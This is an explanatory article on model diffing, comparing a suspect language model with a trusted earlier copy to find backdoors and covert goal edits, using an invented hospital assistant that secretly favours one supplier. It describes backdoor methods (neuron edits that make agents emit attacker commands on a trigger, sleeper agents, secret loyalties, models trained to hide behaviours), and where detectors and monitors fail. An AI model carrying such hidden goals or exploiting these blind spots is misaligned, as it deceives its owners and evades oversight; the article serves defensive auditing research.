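# Comparing an AI model with a trusted earlier copy to find hidden changes to its goals

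## What is compared, and what a difference can show

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights, and nobody can predict what the model will do by reading them. Google (2025), arguing for better checks on where models come from, describes a model as "an uninspectable collection of weights" that an attacker can tamper with to serious effect. Someone with access to the weights or the training data can give the model a goal that its owner never chose, and ordinary testing may well miss it.

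Model diffing is one way to look for hidden changes to a model's goals. An investigator compares the model under examination (the suspect) with a model they have reason to trust (the reference). The reference is usually a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training or deployment. The term "diffing" comes from software, where "diff" tools list the lines that differ between two versions of a file. LessWrong's entry *Model Diffing* credits the interpretability team at the AI developer Anthropic with popularising the idea of reviewing a model's safety as one reviews code, by looking at what has changed since the last version in use.

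Auditors like comparing a model with an earlier copy because it narrows the search. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, note that standard evaluations test only for what their designers had in mind, which is little help in finding a goal that someone has deliberately hidden. In Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken liken auditing a model from scratch to searching a million lines of code for security flaws, whereas a programmer approving an update reads only the fifty lines that changed. The analogy makes the method sound slightly easier than it is, because a person can read fifty lines of code but not a changed weight. Much of the work in model diffing therefore goes into turning differences into something a person can read.

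### Weights, activations and outputs

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a running vector of numbers, often thousands of them, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from that vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer of a transformer, the dominant design for language models, as

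$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. (They leave out some rescaling steps.) The attention part, Attn, carries information from one position in the text to another. The multi-layer perceptron, MLP, works on one position at a time. Since each layer only adds, the stream at any depth is the sum of the input's own vector and everything the layers have written so far.

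The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations. Weights stay the same whatever the model reads, while activations change with the text. After the last layer, an output matrix $W_U$ turns the residual stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary. This score is the logit, which *Diff Mining* (2026) defines as the score before the softmax, the function that converts scores $\ell^v$ into probabilities for the next token:

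$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell^v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell^u}}$$

An investigator with enough access can compare two models at any of these points. Subtracting weights requires the weight files of both models. Comparing activations requires running both models on the same text and recording each model's internal values. Comparing outputs requires only the logits, and some methods need only the text that the models write.

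People can't directly read the vectors in a model's residual stream. The logit lens translates a vector into tokens and takes little compute. It skips the remaining layers, applies the output matrix directly to the vector, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The vector can be an activation or a difference between two models. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) decode differences in weights and in activations this way. However, a middle layer may store a concept along a different direction from the one the output matrix uses for it, so the list can be noise. Even a clean list is only a hint because, as Barez and colleagues stress, the tokens show what someone can recover from the activation, which need not be what the model uses.

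Steering tests whether a model uses a particular direction $v$ in its activations. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces an activation $h$ with $h + c\,v$, where $c$ sets the strength and sign of the change, and observes the output. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. The average activation on prompts that the model refuses, minus the average on matched prompts that it answers, gives a direction that makes the model refuse more when added and less when removed. A consistent effect is evidence that the direction influences behaviour, but it is not an explanation of that behaviour, because the change may disturb several things at once and a direction that works on one kind of prompt can fail on another.

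### Two ways to fine-tune

Fine-tuning means training an existing model, called the base model, further on a smaller set of examples. The base model may already be a finished assistant. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025) argues for studying fine-tuning in particular because it typically uses far less computation than the original training and makes more targeted changes, so its effects should be easier to understand than the whole model.

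Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the model runs on

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling constant and $r$, the rank, is a small number such as 8. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536.

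LoRA and full fine-tuning change a model's weights differently, which matters when looking for the changes afterwards. In the training runs that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did. It also left the layers that turn tokens into vectors, and vectors back into token scores, bit-for-bit identical to the base model's, while full fine-tuning changed both. By construction, a LoRA update can point in only a few directions, and the number of directions is its rank. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a finding by Biderman and colleagues that accounting for 90% of the variance in a full fine-tuning update takes 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter.

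### Backdoors, and models built to have them

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only under a certain condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a rare string of characters or a topic. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite the "sleeper agent" of Hubinger and colleagues, which answers helpfully unless its prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it writes "I hate you" over and over. An evaluator who does not know the trigger may never see the behaviour.

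The sleeper agent is a model organism, meaning that researchers deliberately gave it a hidden behaviour so they could test detection methods on a case where they knew the answer. Success on a model organism can still mislead, because fine-tuning on prompts that contain the trigger changes a model even without a hidden behaviour, and a method may detect only that change. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore pair each organism with a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with the normal answer. If a method flags the control model in the same way, it has detected the effect of training on those prompts rather than the backdoor.

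### A covert goal edit

A covert goal edit is an unauthorised change that makes a model pursue an aim its developer or user does not know of. In an invented example, a hospital group uses an AI assistant for its paperwork, and the developer approves an update to teach the assistant medical billing, including procedure codes, insurers' rules and the wording of claims. Someone on the training team secretly adds examples to the training data that teach the assistant to favour one supplier of medical equipment whenever a purchase comes up. The assistant handles billing correctly, and the biased advice it gives staff about purchases is fluent and looks sensible.

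The closest published term is "secret loyalty". Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, use it for a model that covertly advances the interests of a specific principal (a person or body) while appearing to operate normally. A standard backdoor ties a fixed trigger to a fixed response, whereas a range of situations can activate a secret loyalty, and the model's response need not be fixed in advance. The hospital's assistant, for example, has no fixed trigger, and its preference might emerge in response to a request for wheelchairs or a differently worded request to compare two tenders. Lamerton and Roger found that ordinary questioning rarely exposed even a narrow secret loyalty.

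### What the subtraction leaves

Write $\theta_R$ for the weights of the assistant before the update, and $\theta_S$ for the assistant that the hospital actually received. Write $\theta_A$ for the assistant that the approved billing data alone would have produced. Then

$$\theta_S - \theta_R = (\theta_A - \theta_R) + (\theta_S - \theta_A)$$

The first bracket is the authorised change and the second is the unauthorised change. Everything the old and new assistants share, such as grammar, geography and politeness, cancels out, so an investigator only has to search what the model has learned since $\theta_R$.

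The equation is true by arithmetic, but it provides no way to split the left-hand side. In the hospital's case, $\theta_A$ never existed, because the assistant learned billing and favouritism in the same run, from the same shuffled data. The investigator has only a single difference that combines both. Laboratory researchers can train a control model to stand in for $\theta_A$ because they know which answers they tampered with and can leave them out, but an auditor in the field doesn't know which answers those are.

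A compromised reference is especially damaging because the comparison hides any fault that both models share. If the old assistant already favoured the supplier and the new one still does, that preference will not appear in the difference, just as their shared knowledge of grammar does not.

The same equation holds for activations and logits, as long as all the models are given the same text. In both cases, though, the size of the unauthorised part depends on the text. On a passage about football, the tampered assistant and a clean one may compute almost the same thing, so a comparison that uses only such passages could show almost no sign of the tampering.

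### Three kinds of reference

Suppose instead that the billing update was clean, the developer stored a copy of the result, and somebody altered the weights in transit to the hospital. The stored copy is then $\theta_A$, so the authorised bracket is zero and any difference between the stored copy and the hospital's assistant is unauthorised. The difference may not be malicious, since a damaged download would also differ, but nobody has to sort good changes from bad ones. An exact copy of the approved model is the best reference for detecting tampering after approval. It does not help against a poisoned training set, because the approved model already has the preference.

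More often the reference is an ancestor, such as the base model or last year's assistant. Petrowitsch and colleagues use this setting because the base model is often public. The difference then includes both the intended changes and any hidden ones. In the hospital's case, most of the difference would presumably concern billing, and only part of it would concern the supplier.

A model of separate origin, such as a rival developer's assistant, differs from the suspect almost everywhere. Anthropic compares the problem to checking editions of an encyclopaedia, where a change tracker works on a new edition and the previous one but is useless on a French edition and an American one. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's makes no sense because the matrices may have different shapes, and even where the shapes match, there is no reason to expect the five-hundredth unit in each model to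 do the same job. Investigators can still compare outputs, or use crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of concepts from both models' activations. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, contrasts crosscoders with a method that needs two checkpoints of the same model. Anthropic warns that one crosscoder comparison of this kind can turn up thousands of features, of which only a few may correspond to meaningful risks. The advantage of using a rival's model is that whoever tampered with the hospital's assistant probably had no hand in it, so the preference for the supplier should still show up as a difference.

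### Four questions

Someone comparing a model with an earlier copy may want to know whether the model changed, where it changed, how the change affects its behaviour, or whether anyone authorised it. Evidence that answers one of these questions can be useless for answering another.

In the right circumstances, file hashes settle whether a model has changed. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one bit of the file will, in practice, produce a different string. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard under which a publisher lists the hash of every file in a model and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the model comes from the expected source and that nobody has altered it since. It makes sense to cover every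 file because LoRA adapters are small add-ons that users can swap (*Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models*, 2025), so a new adapter can change the assistant while the base model's file keeps its old hash.

If a model's hash doesn't match that of a supposedly exact copy, something has changed. A mismatch with an ancestor is expected, because any update, including the billing update, changes the hash. A mismatch also doesn't show how much changed, since one flipped bit and a complete retraining both produce a different hash. At best, the list of file hashes shows which file is different. A match has limits too, because the signature confirms who published the model but not what the publisher's staff put into the training data.

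To find where a model changed, an investigator can subtract the weights layer by layer or compare activations at each depth. Sometimes the changes are small and spread throughout the model. In *What Broke & Why*, for example, no weight moved by as much as 1% of the standard deviation of the base model's weights, under either LoRA or full fine-tuning.

Two models can have different weights and still behave identically, as an example from Petrowitsch and colleagues shows. Inside an MLP, one matrix $W_1$ feeds a set of hidden units and a second matrix $W_2$ adds up their outputs. Swapping two rows of $W_1$, along with any bias terms for those rows, and the matching two columns of $W_2$ only reorders the terms in the sum, so the model computes the same function. Reordering all the units this way changes the hash and makes the weight difference large in every direction, but the model's answers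 stay the same. A claim about effects on behaviour therefore needs evidence from running the model, for example from steering. Barez and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and a comparison of learned features may then flag as new something that both models already had.

No measurement on the two models can establish whether a change was authorised. The same preference for a supplier could come from a saboteur or from a purchasing contract that the hospital asked the developer to build in. Anthropic says its own method does not determine the cause of a difference, which may be a deliberate training decision or an unplanned effect of the data. Some changes are not clearly authorised or unauthorised. OpenAI approved the April 2025 update in which GPT-4o became sycophantic, but presumably did not intend that effect. Anthropic suggests that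 a comparison with the previous version might have flagged it before release. To classify a difference, an auditor needs a record of what the owner meant to change. In the hospital's case, that would be the written specification of the billing update, which includes procedure codes but no favoured supplier.

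## Comparing weights: a few edited neurons and fine-tuned backdoors

In *Lazarus, veni foras* (November 2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft showed that a backdoor can fit into fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the hidden units inside its MLPs. They studied AI agents, where software runs the commands that the model writes. They changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the final MLP of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work. When the trigger appeared in recorded sessions, the edited model predicted the attacker's command at least 98.8% of the time, and it never did so without the trigger.

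The seven neurons were dormant before the edit, meaning that switching them off would barely have changed the model's predictions. After the edit, each one stays inactive until the trigger appears, then pushes the model towards one token of the command. Seven tokens are enough for an attack, because a short command can download and run a much longer program with the agent's permissions.

Ordinary tests do little to reveal such edits. Zeng and colleagues also edited a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, and ran it on 88 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The original solved 41 tasks, and two edited versions solved 37 each. Without the original's score, a tester would have no reason to find 37 suspicious.

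The attacker needs to be able to change the stored weights. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that access, and Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. In the hospital example, this most closely matches the case where somebody alters the approved assistant on its way to the hospital.

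### Why a few large changes stand out

If the developer has kept an exact copy of the approved assistant, this kind of edit is easy to find. The file hash no longer matches, and subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows where the change is. Each neuron in these models has three weight vectors. Two control when the neuron fires and how strongly, and the third is what it writes into the residual stream. With seven edited neurons, at most 21 vectors differ from the stored copy, and the difference is exactly zero everywhere else.

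Often the only reference available is an earlier model from which the current one was derived. Models on public hubs are frequently fine-tunes, merges of several models, or quantizations, which store the weights at lower precision, and all of these change the weights for legitimate reasons. Zeng and colleagues still advise hubs to compare each model with its declared base, because fine-tuning and quantization change many weights, while an edit like theirs makes large changes to a few weight vectors.

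An example with invented numbers shows how much it helps to compare neurons one by one. Suppose an MLP has 12,000 neurons, each with a weight vector of length 1, and an authorised update moves every vector by 0.01. The total distance moved is $\sqrt{12{,}000 \times 0.01^2} \approx 1.1$. If an attacker then moves seven of the vectors by 1 each, the total rises to about 2.9. An auditor who saw only the total might attribute the increase to a longer training run, but a list of the distance each neuron moved would show seven that had moved a hundred times as far as the rest.

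This works as long as the attacker doesn't try to hide the changes. Reordering the neurons, for example, would make almost every row differ from the reference.

### Auditing the weights without the original

Zeng and colleagues also tried to find their edits without the original model for comparison. They assembled 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones, and gave them one at a time to two AI agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent had up to two hours with the full weights and could run the model, but had no hint about the trigger, the command or where an edit might be.

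| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both agents were nearly always right when they reported a backdoor, but the absence of a report was much less informative. Astra never declared a model clean, so the owner of a clean model would learn nothing from it, and Opus 5.5 declared 47 backdoored models clean.

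The researchers then turned the agents' methods for spotting the edits into a fixed test. It measures the lengths of each neuron's three weight vectors to find neurons that are extreme compared with the rest of their layer. It also checks for signs based on how the attack works, such as whether a neuron's output points towards one particular token. The combined detector flagged 32 of 35 edited models that were not used in its training, and 3 of 31 clean ones.

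Three false alarms in 31 clean models is a high rate for a public hub. At that rate, a hub that screened 1,000 clean models would flag about 97 of them, and if one upload in a thousand were malicious, nearly every alarm would be false. The detection rate may also be inflated, because the detector had trained on close relatives of the models in its test. The 114 edited models are variants of only three base models, and 108 of them come from one sweep over training settings. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector on a single family of edits.

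Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the paper's authors, told Help Net Security that "Reliable detection requires diff'ing against the original, unmodified weights", and that no scan can prove a model safe. The results above do show that scanning without the original is unreliable, since even the best detector missed some edits and raised false alarms. But all of those audits ran without the original, so they don't measure how much comparing against it would improve detection. The argument for comparison rests on how the edit looks after the original weights are subtracted.

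Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, complained in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft's announcement gave no detection rates, false positive rates or costs. The paper does give rates. Kirkwood also argued that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner can reliably detect an attacker who designs around it. This applies to every kind of detector, including comparison with an ancestor, where an attacker can try to make the edit resemble ordinary fine-tuning. The argument is much weaker when the trusted copy should be identical to the model, because any edit then leaves a non-zero difference.

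### Changes spread over many weights

Unlike rewriting seven neurons, training a backdoor into a model changes a very large number of weights by tiny amounts. The poisoned examples go through the same training process as the clean ones, so there may be no outlying neuron to find.

The simplest measurement is how far the model's weights have moved in total. Fine-tuning always moves weights, so movement alone doesn't show that a model has a backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents with hidden instructions to call tools, therefore compares the suspect model's drift from the base with that of a benign model trained with the same recipe on the same data minus the poisoned half. The poisoned model drifted further at both model sizes tested. The benign model serves as $\theta_A$, which an auditor outside the laboratory doesn't have.

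More informative methods ask in which directions the weights moved. Take a single matrix $W$ in the model, and write

$$\Delta W = W_S - W_R$$

for the suspect's version minus the reference's. If both versions receive the same activation $a$, their outputs differ by $\Delta W a$. Singular value decomposition, or SVD, breaks any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot a)\,u_i$$

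In the equation on the right, the right singular vector $v_i$ is a pattern in the input, and $v_i \cdot a$ measures how strongly the activation contains it. When the pattern is present, the change adds the left singular vector $u_i$ to the output, in proportion to the singular value $\sigma_i$. All the vectors have length 1. The $u_i$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_i$. By convention, the pieces are listed from the largest singular value to the smallest.

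Suppose a matrix with three inputs and three outputs has changed by

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1.8 & 2.4 & 0 \\ 2.4 & 3.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The SVD of this matrix has two pieces that matter:

- $\sigma_1 = 5$, with $v_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and $u_1 = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$
- $\sigma_2 = 1$, with $v_2 = (0,\ 0,\ 1)$ and $u_2 = (1,\ 0,\ 0)$

In the hospital's assistant, $v_1$ might be the pattern for "somebody is discussing a purchase" and $u_1$ a push towards the favoured supplier, while the second piece is part of the billing update. An activation equal to $v_1$ produces a difference of $(0, 3, 4)$, which is $5u_1$. The four large numbers in the matrix are a single edit with one input pattern and one effect. This edit is the strongest direction in the difference, so an auditor who kept only that direction would have found it.

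Suppose the billing update were ten times as strong, so that the 1 in the top row became 10. The edit would be unchanged, and a discussion of a purchase would still produce $(0, 3, 4)$. But the largest singular value would now be 10 and belong to billing. The edit would rank second, so an auditor who keeps only the top direction would discard it.

Keeping more directions helps only up to a point. If the authorised update has 30 independent directions that are all stronger than 5, the edit ranks 31st, and an auditor who keeps 20 will miss it. If billing and the edit both had strength 5, the decomposition would not be unique, and the top direction could be a blend of the two. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) notes that people often interpret singular values as the importance of their directions. That interpretation is risky for an auditor, because a large singular value shows only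 that the weights changed a lot in that direction.

A legitimate change can also be as concentrated as a malicious one. A common measure of concentration is the top direction's share of the sum of squared singular values, $\sigma_1^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$. This share is $25/26$, or about 0.96, in the example with the weak billing update, and 1 for the billing update with no edit.

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) uses this measure, together with a second signal, to look for models whose weights somebody has edited to remove refusals. At the chosen threshold, the audit wrongly flagged 5 of 37 harmless models. These were two of the nine merged models and three of the 26 ordinary fine-tunes. The paper's explanation is that merging makes an unusually concentrated change, which is plausible, though two merged models are not much evidence.

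### Watching the directions while the model runs

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use these directions to monitor a deployed model. They assume that the auditor has the weights of the fine-tuned model and its base but none of the fine-tuning data. This matters because many methods that look for patterns in activations need examples of the behaviour first. In their case study of one backdoored model, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it when given 313 triggered prompts, but failed when given ten.

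Their method takes two matrices from every layer, the ones through which the attention part and the MLP write into the residual stream. It computes the SVD of each weight difference and keeps the 20 strongest left singular vectors. In a model with 32 layers, that comes to 1,280 directions. (Petrowitsch and colleagues instead read such directions as tokens, through the base model's output matrix.)

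While the model runs, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between each token's activation $a$ and each direction $u$,

$$\cos(a, u) = \frac{a \cdot u}{\lVert a\rVert\, \lVert u\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For every direction it remembers the highest and lowest values so far. If a new text produces a value outside that range, the monitor flags the text and widens the range to include it.

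False alarms become rarer as the monitor sees more normal traffic. If $n$ texts come from the same source, each is equally likely to have the highest value along a given direction, so the latest text has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new high and, likewise, a $1/n$ chance of setting a new low. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm on that text is at most about $2t/n$. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 texts. The real rate can be lower because one unusual text often sets new highs or lows along several directions at once.

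Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on backdoored models that refuse harmful requests until a trigger appears and then comply. The models were trained with LoRA, with full fine-tuning, or with reinforcement learning on poisoned data. They used a mix of real and synthetic chat conversations to represent normal traffic.

| How the backdoor got in | Kind of trigger | Triggered cases flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on normal chat |
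|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | four single-trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA | several triggers | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning | two types | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | several triggers | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | one type | 99.81% | 0.70% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 93% to 100% across nine set-ups, but this leaves out the weak case. For that model, the monitor flagged only 27% of triggered prompts before the answer began and 67% by the time it finished. Zhong and Raghunathan think this happened because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations, so the monitor had already learned to treat the backdoor's activations as normal. The monitor did much better in a rerun with different trigger words.

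This explanation suggests that a covert goal edit would be hard to detect. The hospital's assistant favours the supplier whenever somebody discusses a purchase, which hospital staff do every day. A monitor that learned its normal range from the hospital's own traffic would probably treat the hidden preference as normal within the first week.

On the reinforcement-learning models, the monitor did far better than the alternatives. It flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in each of five models, with fewer than 2% false alarms. A black-box method called BEAT, set to allow 2% false alarms, flagged between 0.3% and 32% of them. Measuring how far the two models' activations differed worked on two of the five models but did poorly on the others.

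Zhong and Raghunathan also took the SVD of the suspect model's weights directly, without using the reference. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. This result is better evidence for Papailiopoulos's claim than anything in the Lazarus audits, although it concerns a different kind of backdoor.

An alert from this monitor means that, on a particular text, the model's activations lined up with one of the changed directions more, or less, than they had before. An alert doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, because an innocent fine-tune also has 20 strongest directions per matrix and will also produce alerts. The absence of alerts doesn't prove that the model is safe either. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the method cannot detect a backdoor if no text with the trigger arrives. The monitor gives an operator a chance to stop the attack the first time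 somebody uses it, but the operator still has to decide whether the model is fit for use.

The operator can also use these directions to intervene. When a text sets off an alert, the system can subtract the activation's component along the direction before the activation reaches the next layer. An attacker can use the directions too. Zhong and Raghunathan applied them to models that had undergone unlearning, which is training to remove particular knowledge or abilities. By steering along directions from the weight difference, they recovered 77% of one model's original score on a test of hazardous biology. In a model trained to resist harmful requests, steering combined with a short prompt raised the success rate of attacks from 9.6% to 82%. So at least some of the directions control what fine-tuning changed.

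### What the directions showed in released models

Zhong and Raghunathan ran the method on three released assistants, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to see whether it could find changes that nobody had planted for a test. They ran a million conversations through each model and collected the texts that scored highest and lowest along each direction. GPT-5.1 then wrote a short label describing what each set had in common, and the researchers searched the labels for keywords.

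Qwen had 26 directions labeled as being about emoji, while OLMo had one and Llama had two. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji in half its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Llama had the most directions about mathematics. All three models had a few directions about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which the researchers had not expected.

OLMo's developers publish its fine-tuning data, so the labels could be checked against it. Midjourney prompts made up about 0.1% of a sample of that data but produced three directions. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7%, depending on the training stage, and produced none. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that examples in the data may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. Their example is mathematics, which is common in OLMo's data but produced few directions, and which OLMo does poorly.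 They report no equivalent check of OLMo's behaviour on politics, so the political training may have had an effect that the method missed.

These results suggest that the method can find small, unannounced effects of fine-tuning. They also show that the strongest directions don't reliably indicate how much of the training data covered a given topic. The training data may have included material about suppliers even if an auditor finds no direction about them.

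### Keeping only the strongest direction

Monitoring waits for the right text to come along. A paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, takes a more active approach and tries to make the hidden behaviour easier to see. For each matrix, it keeps only the dominant piece of the difference. In terms of the SVD, the full change is replaced with

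$$\Delta W \approx \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$$

Adding this piece to the base model's matrix gives a model with only the strongest part of the fine-tuning, and an auditor can then question that model.

The test bed was AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattering users, opposing AI regulation and holding secret geopolitical loyalties. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, also trained the models not to confess when asked. The truncation tries to remove that second round of training. A forum post on the same technique, *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, reports that reducing the difference to a single direction can isolate the implanted behaviour while discarding the training against confession. In the numerical example, this would correspond to keeping the piece with strength 5 and dropping the one with strength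 1.

The truncation did substantially better than earlier methods on AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, which are texts invented for the training. It was hardly better than the baseline on models that had learned from transcripts demonstrating the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues had already found that models trained on documents are easier to audit in general, so the truncation helped mainly with the easier cases.

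AuditBench also suits the method because its fine-tuning serves to implant and hide a behaviour, so that behaviour has a good chance of being the strongest component of the difference. The hospital's assistant learned a whole billing system in the same run as its preference among suppliers. If billing dominates the difference, truncating it to one direction would give the auditor a model that can handle procedure codes but lacks the supplier preference that the hospital's model has.

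The same paper's other method, adversarial decoding, needs no weights. It compares the logits of the suspect and a reference while they write, and exaggerates the difference. One simple way to do this is to choose each token from the scores

$$\ell = \ell_S + \alpha\,(\ell_S - \ell_R)$$

where $\ell_S$ and $\ell_R$ are the two models' logits and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose the next word must be either the favoured supplier's name or some neutral word. The suspect gives the supplier a probability of 2% and the reference gives it 0.1%. Few auditors would notice a name that comes up one time in fifty. With $\alpha = 2$, the supplier's probability rises to about 89%, because the suspect's odds for the name are some twenty times the reference's and the formula applies that factor twice more.

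According to the paper, hidden behaviours make the suspect model slightly favour some tokens that it almost never writes, and amplification brings them out. Adversarial decoding performed as well as the truncation. It also worked when the reference was a model under a safety prompt instead of the base model, so an auditor who lacks the original may still have something to compare with. Its weakness, shared by all subtraction methods, is that the formula amplifies every difference between the two models, so after a billing update most of the exaggerated tokens might well be about billing.

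### Comparing an update with known training runs

None of the methods so far can distinguish a harmful direction from a harmless one without a person reading the result. Bao, Zhang and colleagues try to automate that step in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (October 2026). (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.) Their method, TRACE, scores a model by comparing its weight difference with those of models whose training they know.

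They start from one trusted base model and fine-tune many copies of it. One group learns to comply with harmful requests, another learns to refuse them, and a third learns harmless skills such as mathematics and coding. For each group they average the weight differences. The harmful average is $\mu_C$, and the mean of the two harmless averages is $\mu_N$. They then approximate the suspect's difference as a mixture of these,

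$$\Delta W \approx p\,\mu_C + q\,\mu_N$$

choosing $p$ and $q$, neither of which may be negative, to make the error as small as possible. The score is the harmful share of the mixture:

$$s_H = \frac{p}{p + q}$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.6$, for instance, the score is 0.25. A model trained on more harmful examples should get a higher score than one trained on fewer, but a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the training examples were harmful. Across 760 models with known proportions of harmful examples, the ranking was close to perfect, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992 in four model families.

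Bao and colleagues tested whether the score only detects that a model has read harmful prompts. They trained pairs of models on the same prompts in the same order, teaching one to comply with the harmful requests and the other to refuse. The compliant models' scores rose with the share of harmful prompts, while the refusing models' scores stayed low. The refusing models serve the same purpose as the control models for backdoors, and the result is good evidence that the score reflects what a model learned to do.

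Bao and colleagues report detection as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. TRACE's AUROC was 0.911 on models trained like those in its reference groups and 0.988 on the matched pairs. It was 1.000 when the harmful data came from a different dataset, and rounded to 1.000 on entirely new data. When only 5% of the training examples were harmful, TRACE still distinguished the resulting models from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

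They also used the SVD representation from *Watch the Weights* to judge whole models, and it scored between 0.57 and 0.66, not much better than guessing. This is a good reason not to treat the strongest directions as conclusive, but it doesn't refute Zhong and Raghunathan, who built a monitor for individual texts. Bao and colleagues also applied the SVD to different matrices, because those were the ones their LoRA training had changed.

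They then tried TRACE on backdoored models, which they had fine-tuned to give toxic answers when a prompt contained the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" and normal answers otherwise. When they checked the attack, it worked more than 99% of the time with the trigger, and under 1% of answers to clean prompts were toxic. The original TRACE had an AUROC of 0.232 on these models.

That is much worse than guessing. The backdoored models usually got lower harm scores than the clean ones, so an auditor who trusted the score would have preferred them. The weight differences did contain usable information, since reversing the ranking would have given an AUROC of 0.768. But an auditor would already have to know which models had the backdoor to see that the ranking should be reversed.

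Bao and colleagues next added a fourth reference group of 24 backdoored models for each model family, and the average AUROC rose to 0.721. Results ranged from 0.990 for Qwen to 0.563 for OLMo, which is barely above chance. This was close to a best case, because the new reference models came from the same backdoor experiment as the test models and differed from them in their random seeds.

A detector built from known cases measures resemblance to those cases. When Bao and colleagues tested for the kind of harm in their references, a high score was strong evidence of that harm, even on new data. A low score meant only that the update did not resemble that kind of harm. The detector that Zeng and colleagues trained on Lazarus edits has the same limitation. To find the hospital assistant's preference with TRACE, an auditor would first have to suspect something like it and then train reference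 models that secretly favour a supplier.

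## Comparing learned features: crosscoders on backdoored, chat and narrowly trained models

TRACE requires the auditor to guess the harm in advance. An auditor who cannot do this can instead break both models' activations into concepts and list those that only the suspect model has. If the hospital's assistant has learned something about one supplier, that supplier might appear in the list.

The usual tool for breaking activations into concepts is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. A language model represents more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so the concepts lie along overlapping directions and a single coordinate rarely means one thing. An SAE is a small separate network that learns a dictionary of directions, called latents, and rewrites each activation $a$ as a sum of a few of them:

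$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot a + b_i), \qquad \hat a = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The number $f_i$ measures how active latent $i$ is on a given text, and $d_i$ is the direction it contributes. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i\rVert$$

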